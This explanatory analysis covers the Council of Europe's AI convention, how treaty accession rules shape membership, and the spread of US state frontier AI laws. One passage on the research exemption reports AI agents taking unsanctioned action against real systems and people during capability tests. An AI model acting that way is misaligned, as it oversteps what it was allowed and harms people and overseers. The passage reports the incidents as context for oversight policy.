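The convention has 36 articles, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Seven short articles set out principles, including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the people concerned must have enough information to contest its decisions and a way to complain to an authority.

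Article 16 requires parties to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. These measures must include testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". Parties must also consider whether to ban some uses of AI, but they do not have to ban any.

The convention lets governments meet many of these duties with laws they already have. Each party designates an independent body to oversee compliance at home and reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can make recommendations but cannot inspect or punish anyone.

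### What each party decides for itself

A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, Article 3 requires it only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's purpose. The party can do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or joins, and can change the declaration at any time. According to *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) by Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that observed the negotiations, other measures could include non-binding codes or self-regulation.

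Three signatories have made declarations so far, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway and the European Union will apply the convention's obligations to private companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures instead. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to make theirs.

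Article 3 also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. A government could therefore use a powerful model for intelligence work or in its armed forces without applying the convention's rules on transparency, testing or remedies.

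### How little it asks of frontier developers

The convention has no rules specific to frontier AI. It defines an AI system broadly and has no separate category for general-purpose models. It does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft or report a serious incident. The EU's AI Act and a few American state laws impose such duties in various ways. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would threaten the right to life, so a party could address that risk under Article 16. But the party would decide how, and if it had chosen other appropriate measures for companies, it might address the risk without binding the developer.

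Critics of the convention concentrated on private companies and national security, but its exemption for research and development may matter more for frontier AI. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its capabilities in training, and every system built on it inherits them. They also report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

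Incidents like these might count as testing that interferes with human rights, in which case the convention would apply. But each party would judge this for its own companies, and none has to tell the others about a particular incident. Article 25 may be the most useful provision here. It applies despite the research exemption, and it requires parties to exchange information "as appropriate" about significant effects of AI on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research.

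Some legislators want a different treaty for these risks. In Switzerland, which has signed the convention, fifteen members of parliament filed a motion asking the government to use the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to start work on a binding agreement about severe risks, but the government rejected it (Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026)).

### Who may join, and when

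Article 30 opens the convention for signature to the Council's 46 members, the European Union and the non-member states that took part in the drafting. Council of Europe (2025), a note by the organisation's treaty office, lists eleven of these: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. There is no deadline for signing. Every other state must wait until the convention is in force, and then needs an invitation under Article 31.

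| Group | Route | Signed by 23 October 2026 | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Signature and ratification | Yes | Yes |
| 27 EU member states | Signature and ratification | 0 | 0 |
| 19 other Council of Europe members | Signature and ratification | 15 | 0 |
| 11 non-members that took part in drafting | Signature and ratification | 5 | 0 |
| The other 137 members of the United Nations | Invitation, once the treaty is in force | Not possible | Not possible |

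As with the Budapest Convention, the AI convention enters into force three full months after five states, including three Council members, have ratified it. If the remaining ratifications arrived before the end of 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. An outside state would still have to obtain an invitation, deposit its instrument of accession and wait another three months. Even if every government acted quickly, that state would be very unlikely to become a party before autumn 2027.

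Early applicants should find it easier to join than later ones. An applicant to the Budapest Convention needs the consent of 82 parties, but the first state to apply to the AI convention might need the consent of only five or six, along with the usual majority of the Council's ministers. The European Union will have its own veto because it is a party itself. Any European party could block an invitation to China, for example, but the United States could not unless it ratifies.

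Article 31 requires fairly little of a state before it joins, and has no test of its laws like the one for Convention 108 on data protection. Admission is still strict, because the parties can refuse a state for any reason or none. The preamble suggests what they will look for, since it refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values".

Under Article 23, the Conference of the Parties may restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating its principles. The Committee of Ministers can trigger similar measures against a party outside the Council by ending relations with it on comparable grounds. The case of Russia, which left the Council a few weeks before the negotiations began but remained a party to Convention 108, probably influenced the clause. Any party can leave the AI convention with about three months' notice.

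### Twenty-one signatories and one ratification

Ten signatories, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, signed on the first day. Montenegro followed that November, and seven more signed in 2025, among them Canada, Japan and Switzerland. Only Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania had signed in 2026 by 23 October, when the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories. Only the Union appears to have ratified the convention by early December. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records its consent in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the Union deposited its ratification in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe (2026)).

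The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. None of the 27 EU member states has signed separately, probably because the AI Act has given the Union authority over most of the subject, much as an EU regulation did with child abduction under the Hague convention. The Union's ratification covers the territory of all 27 countries, but it counts as only one of the five required ratifications and does not count towards the three required from Council members. Unless EU states join separately, those three will have to come from the Council's 19 other members, all of which have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.

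Any states can meet this low threshold if enough of them belong to the Council. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, San Marino and the European Union could together bring the convention into force. That would avoid the deadlock that has held up the nuclear test ban treaty, but the convention might start without any party that hosts a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues treat the United States and China as the only countries that host one. They place France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below the frontier, based on estimates of the computing power used to train their models.

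Eleven non-members took part in the drafting, but China and India did not, so neither can sign. Five of the eleven were Latin American, Japan was the only one from East, South or Southeast Asia, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was final. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru took part but have not signed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) found that by July 2025 no country from the "Global Majority" (roughly, developing countries) had signed. Uruguay signed that September and is still the only Latin American signatory.

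Taking part in the drafting has been a poor predictor of membership so far. India's main complaint about the Budapest Convention was that India had no hand in drafting it, but six of the eleven outside states that helped draft the AI convention have not even signed it. Some may be waiting to see whether it enters into force, and they lose little by waiting because there is no deadline for signing.

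The slow pace of ratification is harder to blame on the convention's obligations, which are very flexible. One explanation is that ratification brings few benefits. A party to the Budapest Convention gets help with electronic evidence, and a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its access to certain chemicals. A party to the AI convention gets a seat at its conference but must submit reports, and parties outside the Council of Europe must also help pay for the monitoring.

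### The concession on private companies

The scope of the convention was the most disputed question in the talks. According to Global Partners Digital, leaks and press reports indicated that several governments, above all the United States, did not want the convention to apply directly to private companies. *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, lists Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan alongside the United States. The European Union countered with a text with no default exemption for companies.

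According to Ævarsdóttir's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, a drafting group open only to potential parties settled some of the final compromises, particularly on scope, at the very last stage. The full committee, where civil society groups could speak, then had no time for meaningful analysis and debate. It approved the draft in March 2024. The network of European human rights institutions objected to the contents and the procedure, and the committee "took note" (Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024)).

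Critics thought the governments had conceded too much. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had advised the EU's delegation throughout. He warned that the draft could prove a "missed opportunity" (EDPS, 2024). He thought the provisions were so general and declarative that parties would apply them differently, and he regretted that the draft had no "red lines" banning the most dangerous uses. CAIDP complained that the text did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, those in the private sector. Ævarsdóttir called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and proposed amendments that would have narrowed the security exemption, removed the defence exclusion and protected whistleblowers. None of these amendments is in the text that ministers adopted a month later.

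Civil society groups had argued in a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, that if the United States feared a conflict with American law, it should take an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. Instead, Article 3 of the final text gives every party the choice that the United States wanted. Article 34 forbids all reservations except one that lets federal states limit their duties in areas their constituent states control.

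The practical difference may be smaller than the critics feared, because a party that wants to bind its companies can still do so, as Norway and the European Union intend. The five governments that wanted a narrow scope would probably have made a reservation if they could. But a reservation would have made full coverage the rule and shown who departed from it, whereas under Article 3 both options count equally as compliance. The Council also refuses reservations made after a state has joined, while a party can amend its Article 3 declaration at any time, even to weaken it.

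Nobody outside the drafting group can know whether the United States would have left without this concession, though it did sign on the first day. The concession would be difficult to undo because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so any party that benefits from the choice could block the change. Governments that want stricter rules would do better to put them in a separate protocol, which the preamble allows for. The data protection supervisor cited as a precedent the Council's convention on biomedicine, which has a protocol that bans human cloning.

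### What an American signature is worth

The United States shows little sign of ratifying soon. Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a federal government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. A signature does not count towards the five ratifications, and only parties can sit in the Conference of the Parties or vote on accession.

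The usual duty of signatories before ratification constrains them only weakly when the treaty lets each government choose how to meet its obligations. Signing does not reserve a place in the treaty either. The United States could ratify without an invitation because it took part in the drafting, and Australia, which has not signed, could sign and ratify on the same day.

Signing the nuclear test ban treaty has had more practical value than signing the AI convention, because the test ban's signatories set up an organisation to build the monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The AI convention has no such body. The committee that drafted it continued to work on a non-binding method for assessing risks, but states can take part in the committee without having signed the convention.

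The American signature may still have some political use. A later administration could ratify the convention, which the United States helped to write, without reopening negotiations. The signature probably also made the convention look less European. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, three weeks after a new administration took office in Washington, so they evidently did not need assurance that the United States would ratify.

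The flexible rule on companies is easier to defend as a concession if Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan ratify the convention, because it will have helped to bring in four governments that had wanted a narrower treaty. None of them has ratified yet. If they also stay out, the states that bring the convention into force will have a weaker text because of governments that never joined.

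## How far accession rules explain membership

The AI convention is too new to show whether its invitation rule will keep states out, but the older treaties have long enough records to compare.

| Treaty | Who can join from outside, and when | Terms of entry | Entry threshold | Parties | Key states missing | Use by non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Any state, if all parties agree to invite it | A law or draft that matches the treaty | 5 ratifications, 3 from Council of Europe members | 82 in June 2026, 2 more since | China, India, Russia | At least 67 states with no formal tie have drawn on it |
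| UN cybercrime convention (2024) | Any state, freely: signature until the end of 2026, accession after that | None in advance | 40 ratifications | Not in force (3 ratifications) | United States and Japan have not signed | Too early to tell |
| Convention 108 (1981) | Any state, by invitation | A committee's opinion on its data protection law | 5 ratifications (the 2018 revision needs 38 and has 34) | 55 | United States, China, India, Japan | A model for many national laws |
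| Apostille Convention (1961) | Any state, freely, but without effect for parties that object | None in advance | 3 ratifications | 130 | None of the largest economies | Little |
| Child Abduction Convention (1980) | Any state, freely, but only with parties that accept it | None in advance | 3 ratifications | 103 | India, mainland China | Little |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Any state, freely, at any time | Non-nuclear status for all but five states, with inspections to follow | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | 191, counting North Korea | India, Israel, Pakistan | India applies the nuclear suppliers' export guidelines |
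| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any state, freely, since entry into force | Declaration and destruction of any weapons, under inspection | Any 65 ratifications | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Unclear |
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | Any state, freely: signature until entry into force, accession after that | None in advance | 44 named states, of which 35 have ratified | Not in force (179 ratifications) | United States, China, Russia, India | Moratoria on testing; China and the United States host monitoring stations |
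| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | 57 states and the EU can sign; others need an invitation, once it is in force | No review of laws | 5 ratifications, 3 from Council of Europe members | Not in force (1 ratification) | United States has only signed; China and India need an invitation | Too early to tell |

Treaties with more open accession clauses tend to have more parties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which any state can join, have more than 190 each. The two Hague conventions have 130 and 103, and the two treaties that admit outsiders by invitation have 84 and 55.

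But the treaties also differ in what they require of new members. Most states give up little by renouncing weapons they do not have, whereas a cybercrime or data protection treaty requires new laws and trained officials to apply them. Treaties with similar accession clauses can also differ in membership. Convention 108 is twenty years older than the Budapest Convention but has about two-thirds as many parties.

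The missing states are more informative than the totals. For India and Israel, a treaty's subject predicts the government's choice better than its accession clause does. India is outside five of the treaties in the table, and their clauses are of three kinds. The Budapest Convention and Convention 108 require an invitation, accession to the Child Abduction Convention takes effect separately with each member that accepts it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban treaty are open to everyone. India did join the Apostille and chemical weapons conventions. Israel joined the Budapest Convention, which required the consent of every party, but has stayed out of three weapons treaties that it could join without anyone's consent.

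Non-parties have made the most use of the two treaties that are hardest to join, the Budapest Convention and Convention 108. This is probably because both mainly set out provisions for national statutes, which any parliament can copy. A country cannot get the benefit of the Apostille Convention by copying it, because that benefit depends on other countries accepting its certificates.

### What each rule does to membership and content

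In *The Formation of International Treaties*, the economists Fon and Parisi (2005) model three types of treaty and argue that the choice among them affects how a treaty's membership and content develop. A closed treaty admits a new member only if all the signatories approve and amend the original agreement. A semi-open treaty admits one if a majority of members approve, and an open treaty lets other states accede without such a vote.

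A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose every member must make the same effort x, loses x²/2 by doing so, and gains b for each unit of effort by each other member. With n members, each member's payoff is b(n − 1)x − x²/2. Two founders with b = 3 do best at x = 3, where each gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.

Now a less interested state, with b = 1, considers joining. At x = 3 its payoff would be 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, which is above zero, so it would join an open treaty as written. The founders' payoff would rise to 13.5, because a third state would now be making the effort. The founders could do better still in a closed treaty, where admission comes with an amendment. The newcomer would accept any level up to x = 4, where its payoff falls to zero, and at a level close to 4 the founders would get almost 16. The closed rule therefore gives a stricter treaty with the same members.

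The founders of an open treaty could try to get the same result by writing a level close to 4 into the text from the start. But a fourth state, with b = 0.6, would gain 0.9 by joining at x = 3 and lose about 0.8 at x = 4, so it would not join under the stricter text. The founders of a closed treaty could amend the text again to let it in, but every member would have to agree each time, which is manageable among three states and very slow among eighty.

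The semi-open rule matters when members disagree about a candidate. If the third state distrusted the fourth, it could block the fourth's admission under a closed treaty, but the two founders could outvote it under a semi-open one. Under an open treaty, the third state would have no say.

This assumes that outsiders get nothing from a treaty. That is roughly true of the electronic evidence that parties to the Budapest Convention exchange, but states outside a nuclear test ban still benefit from it. If a state benefits from the members' restraint whether or not it joins, joining only adds the cost of x²/2, so even a fully open accession clause will not attract it. Negotiators then need another incentive, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members.

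Real treaties fit the three categories only loosely. The Budapest Convention requires unanimous consent to admit a new member, as a closed treaty does, but the newcomer must accept the existing text, so the parties cannot use admission to renegotiate it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is open but fixes a newcomer's status. Pairwise accession under the Hague conventions fits none of the categories.

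### Starting with the most committed states

The founders in the example were also the keenest states, which is arguably the right way to begin. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, point out that many international organisations start much smaller than their designers eventually want them to be, and expand over time. Their explanation is that a few committed states can agree on deeper commitments, meaning ones that change more of what members do, than a large mixed group can. They can then admit others as those become willing to accept the terms.

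Suppose five states have preferred levels of strictness of 9, 8, 5, 3 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Having no treaty counts as 0, and each state prefers the outcome closest to its own number. If all five negotiate together and decide by majority, they settle on 5, because a majority would vote down anything higher or lower. All five prefer that result to no treaty, since even the two states at 3 are closer to 5 than to 0.

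If the two strictest states begin alone, they can agree on level 8. The state that prefers 5 will join them, since 8 is closer to its ideal than no treaty. The two states that prefer 3 will stay out. The treaty will then have three members at level 8, whereas starting with all five states would give five members at level 5.

Neither treaty is clearly better. The smaller, stricter one changes slightly less in total, with levels that add up to 24, compared with 25 for the larger one. If any state without rules can cause the harm, the two states outside the smaller treaty may matter more than the extra strictness of the other three.

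The strategy also depends on how members change the rules later. If the two outsiders come to prefer 4.5 and join, the five members can then vote the level back down to 5. Requiring unanimous consent for amendments would prevent this, but it would also let any newcomer block further tightening.

Some evidence of that second problem comes from world trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1948 with 23 members, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Both took decisions by consensus in practice. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) estimates how much more two members traded with each other than one would otherwise expect, and whether this changed as the organisations grew. The effect of each organisation on trade was largest when it had the fewest members, shrank as countries joined, and eventually became statistically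 insignificant.

Bearce and colleagues blame the need for consensus. Members could not agree to restrict newer forms of protection, so governments replaced tariffs with other barriers, and under the GATT a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. This is plausible, but much else changed over the decades in which membership grew. They also note that the first tariff cuts were the easy ones because tariffs were very high after the Second World War. Later members may have had less left to gain.

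Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, challenges the argument's assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. In Gilligan's model, that assumption creates the trade-off between breadth and depth. If each member can commit to a different level, the trade-off disappears for many kinds of problem. In the five-state example, the strict states could promise 9 and 8 and the others 5, 3 and 3, and no state would have to weaken its commitment.

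A treaty can set different obligations for different members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does this with its two classes, and members of the Food Aid Convention each pledge their own amount. This works less well where one member's weak standards undermine the rest. For example, personal data can flow between parties to Convention 108, so a lower standard in one country affects people in the others.

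Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off depends on timing. It exists when a group of states concludes its initial trade agreement, because a large group has more varied preferences, but it should be absent from follow-up agreements. The GATT figures suggest the reverse, though the GATT's difficulty was in changing an old agreement rather than negotiating a new one, as states do in a follow-up agreement.

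A government that wants a demanding treaty has options besides a small membership. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists side payments, technical assistance, and clauses that let a state adjust or leave its commitments if they turn out badly. An easy exit makes joining safer but makes it riskier to rely on other members, as North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed.

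### The arithmetic of unanimous consent

A treaty's founders can control who joins later by giving each party a veto over new members. If each of n parties refuses a candidate with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, the candidate has an 82 per cent chance of joining a treaty with 20 parties and a 45 per cent chance with 80. A veto therefore makes joining harder as the treaty gains parties.

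Under a two-thirds majority rule with 82 parties, a candidate would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time even if each party had a 20 per cent chance of refusing.

The Budapest Convention's record does not fit the unanimity calculation. At least 49 states have received an invitation: 34 had joined by invitation by June 2026, 13 still held one, and Burkina Faso and Niger had let theirs lapse. If an average of 40 parties had each had a 1 per cent chance of refusing each invitation, the chance of 49 approvals in a row would be less than one in 100 million. So either parties refuse far less often than that, or they refuse out of public view.

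Probably both are true, since the secretariat's early consultations leave no public record and a government that expects trouble may never write to the Council of Europe. Refusals are also not independent. If the 26 EU members that are parties to the Budapest Convention acted as one, there would be 57 separate decisions instead of 82, and the calculated chance that no party refuses, at p = 1 per cent, would rise from 44 to 56 per cent. Nor is p fixed, since a government that objects alone has to justify itself to its partners and can often get what it wants by asking for changes instead.

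The WTO is the opposite case, because its written two-thirds rule makes joining look easier than it is. Davis and Wilf (2017) report in *Joining the Club* that members typically decide by consensus, and that one government can stop an application long before any vote. Iran applied in 1996, but the United States refused until 2005 to let a working party form to negotiate Iran's terms. By then, Washington and the Europeans wanted to encourage Iran in talks about its nuclear programme. Between 2011 and 2015 the members would not agree on a chairperson, so the working party did little.

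The two cases suggest that the number of votes an accession clause requires is a poor measure of how hard a treaty is to join. It matters more whether existing members have a reason to keep a particular candidate out, and whether they can delay its entry without rejecting it.

### What the statistical studies found

Only a few researchers have used statistics to study why some treaties attract more members than others. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) published the broadest study of treaty design, *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*. They took 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country and counted how many states had ratified each by 2006. They also recorded whether each text had certain features, such as numerical targets or a fund for poorer members. Their model adjusted for how long each treaty had been open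 and for its subject.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | Statistically significant at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, quantified obligations | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Assistance to any member | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance to developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
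| Protects a global or shared resource | −45% | Yes |

Bernauer and colleagues found that precise targets discouraged states from joining environmental treaties, while monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. They conclude that negotiators need not always weaken a treaty to gain members. But they could record only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause, and they accept that most such clauses may have little force. If so, the lack of an effect is better evidence about environmental treaties than about governments' attitude to inspection.

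The finding on obligations is also less firm than it looks, because Bernauer and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant negative effect in the working-paper version of the study.

The 648 per cent figure for assistance to developing countries may also partly reflect the ambition of the treaties that offer it, which are often large United Nations agreements meant for the whole world. But assistance had a stronger effect among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the money and training mattered.

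The model's predictions for individual treaties were sometimes far from the actual numbers. It predicted 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109, and 56 for the main convention on pollution from ships, which had 26.

The study cannot test accession clauses because every treaty in its sample was open to all states. Testing them requires a treaty that lets its members choose whom to admit, so research on the GATT and the WTO is useful.

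Davis and Wilf measured how long countries took to apply to a trade organisation once they were eligible, and how long their negotiations then lasted, from 1948 to 2014. They found that political ties explained more than whether a country had already opened its markets.

- **Democracy.** Among countries that had not yet applied, one that scored ten points higher on a 21-point scale of democracy was between 1.7 and 2.2 times as likely to apply in a given year, depending on the model.
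- **Allies.** Each additional ally inside the organisation raised that likelihood by 6 or 7 per cent.
- **Votes at the United Nations.** A country in the upper quartile for voting with the United States was about 23 percentage points more likely to have applied in its first year of eligibility than one in the lower quartile.
- **Trade openness.** More open economies applied sooner in the simplest model, but the relationship weakened and lost significance once alliances and UN votes were in the model.

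The pattern was similar among 80 countries that had to negotiate. Democracies and countries that voted with the United States finished sooner, but open economies did not. South Korea, an American ally with high tariffs, joined in 1967 after three meetings of its working party. Poland joined the same year with a planned economy, because Washington hoped to loosen Poland's ties to Moscow. China applied in 1986, but members suspended the talks after the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, and China did not join until 2001.

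GATT's record casts doubt on the advice to start with committed states and admit others as they become willing. GATT members had the power to screen candidates in that way, but they often used it to reward friends instead. Members need discretion over admission to protect a treaty's standards, but they can also use it to admit states that don't meet them.

Davis and Wilf also come closest to testing free accession. Until 1994, former colonies of GATT members could join without negotiating or facing a vote, so their decisions almost entirely reflect how much they wanted to join. The time they took still varied widely, and some waited for years. Those with closer political ties to the members applied sooner.

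A forerunner of pairwise accession appeared in the same period. When Japan joined the GATT in 1955, with strong American support, some members that feared its exports could not, or would not, keep it out. They accepted its membership but refused for several years to give it the tariff treatment that other members received.

### Research on entry thresholds

There is much less research on the conditions for a treaty to enter into force. The one attempt to count them across subjects is an undergraduate paper, Diallo's *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (2014), which coded 74 treaties on security, the environment, human rights and economics. It classed a threshold as high if particular states, or a particular group of states, had to ratify, and as low if a set number of any states was enough. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had a high threshold.

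Diallo argues that negotiators set demanding conditions where states are tempted to free-ride on others' efforts. This would explain the human rights figure, because a government that respects its citizens' rights is not put at a disadvantage when a neighbour refuses to do the same. But the sample is small, with only twelve economic treaties, and a split into high and low cannot distinguish a treaty that names three states from one that names 44.

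A treaty that needs ratification by 44 named states, as the test ban treaty does, is much harder to bring into force than one that needs any 65 ratifications. If each of the 44 ratified with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, all of them would do so only about one time in ten. The other treaty enters into force if any third of the world's states join. The test ban treaty's condition works like the unanimity rule in the Budapest Convention, except that a single refusal stops the whole treaty from entering into force, while under the Convention it blocks only one candidate.

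Thresholds may also change what governments do at home. Diallo cites a 2009 report for the UN's disarmament research institute in which Rebecca Johnson found that officials often consider the threshold when they debate whether a treaty is worth joining. A condition that names the major powers reassures a cautious parliament that its country will not be bound alone, while a low numerical threshold does not, though it can create a deadline, as it did for the US Senate in 1997.

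### Why none of this settles the question

Koremenos and colleagues argue that states choose membership rules to suit the problem they face. If so, differences in membership between the Budapest Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention may reflect the different problems they address as well as their different rules. The governments that a restrictive clause keeps out might also have stayed out under an open one. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with the features they studied. To separate cause from effect, they would have needed an outside influence on each of eight features that affected ratification only through that feature, and they did not think anyone could find all eight.

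Studying only existing treaties may lead researchers to underestimate how much strict obligations deter states from joining. Negotiators may soften obligations in advance to attract reluctant states, and talks that collapse leave no treaty to count.

Governments also respond to each other's decisions. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* uses a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and one state's decision can speed up or delay another's, depending on the benefits to members and outsiders. Trade limits on non-parties would speed up joining, since each new member leaves outsiders with fewer suppliers. If 22 states ratify the chemical weapons treaty in the six months before it takes effect, their ratifications are not 22 independent pieces of evidence about its terms.

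Who joins a treaty can also affect its content. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, studied 371 environmental treaties and found that states amended a treaty more often if few signatories had ratified it, or if many other states had acceded. China and India at first refused to ratify the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because it offered developing countries too little help. The parties amended it in 1990 to provide that help. Anyone who looks only at the final text and membership will correctly conclude that the assistance attracted members but miss that the refusal led to it.

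Most of the data come from environmental and trade agreements. A government that joins a trade organisation gains access to markets, and one that joins a fisheries treaty may get a share of the catch. It is unclear how far the findings apply to treaties on weapons or police powers, where the main question is often whether to trust the other side.

The parties might also have behaved the same way without the treaty, as most early members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably would have. A strict entry test makes this harder to study, because it fills the treaty with states that comply and researchers cannot tell how many would have complied anyway. A treaty that admits only states that already comply can at most keep them complying. Davis and Wilf observe that the GATT had more room to change countries' policies if they joined for political reasons, before they had liberalised.

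The best evidence would come from a treaty whose joining rule changed while its subject stayed the same. The closest case is the Child Abduction Convention, after Opinion 1/13 required EU members to accept accessions jointly. Cabo Verde then waited years longer for its first EU partner than Morocco had before the ruling. No government designed the ruling with either country in mind, so this is a cleaner comparison than any between two treaties. It suggests that the joining rule affects how quickly countries gain treaty partners. But it covers very few countries, and Morocco's links with France, Spain and the Netherlands gave those governments a reason to hurry that they may not have had with anyone else.

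## How frontier AI safety rules have spread so far

No binding treaty sets rules specifically for frontier AI developers, but such rules have spread quickly since 2023. The European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to manage severe risks or report on them. The American states mostly copied one another, and the EU requires foreign companies to follow its rules if they sell in Europe. Governments have also signed declarations, collected pledges from companies and set up a network of testing institutes, none of which creates legal obligations.

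### One text in three American states

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first American state law aimed at frontier developers. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. Within weeks, Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) suggested that other states might copy the law.

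New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it substantially, according to her memo (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In March 2026 she signed the amendment, which replaced much of the act's text with California's (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws.

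| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
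| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York adopted some of California's wording almost unchanged. The first version of New York's act applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the final version uses California's definitions. Under the New York act, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. California's law requires the same four items in the same order.

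New York kept its own deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The New York legislature had first voted for fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The same scale of fines then appeared in Illinois.

The audit requirement spread less directly. It was in the bill that Newsom vetoed and in early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but neither law kept it. Illinois enacted it, so legislators evidently copy from each other's failed bills as well as from their laws. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have suitable expertise and no financial conflict of interest, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

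None of the three states kept a proposed ban on releasing dangerous models. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act has no such ban.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes "a de facto national compliance standard". The second description fits better for now, since a developer that meets the shortest deadline and hires an auditor will satisfy most requirements in all three states. That could change if more states add their own requirements. Congress could also override the state laws, although the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium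 on them in July 2025.

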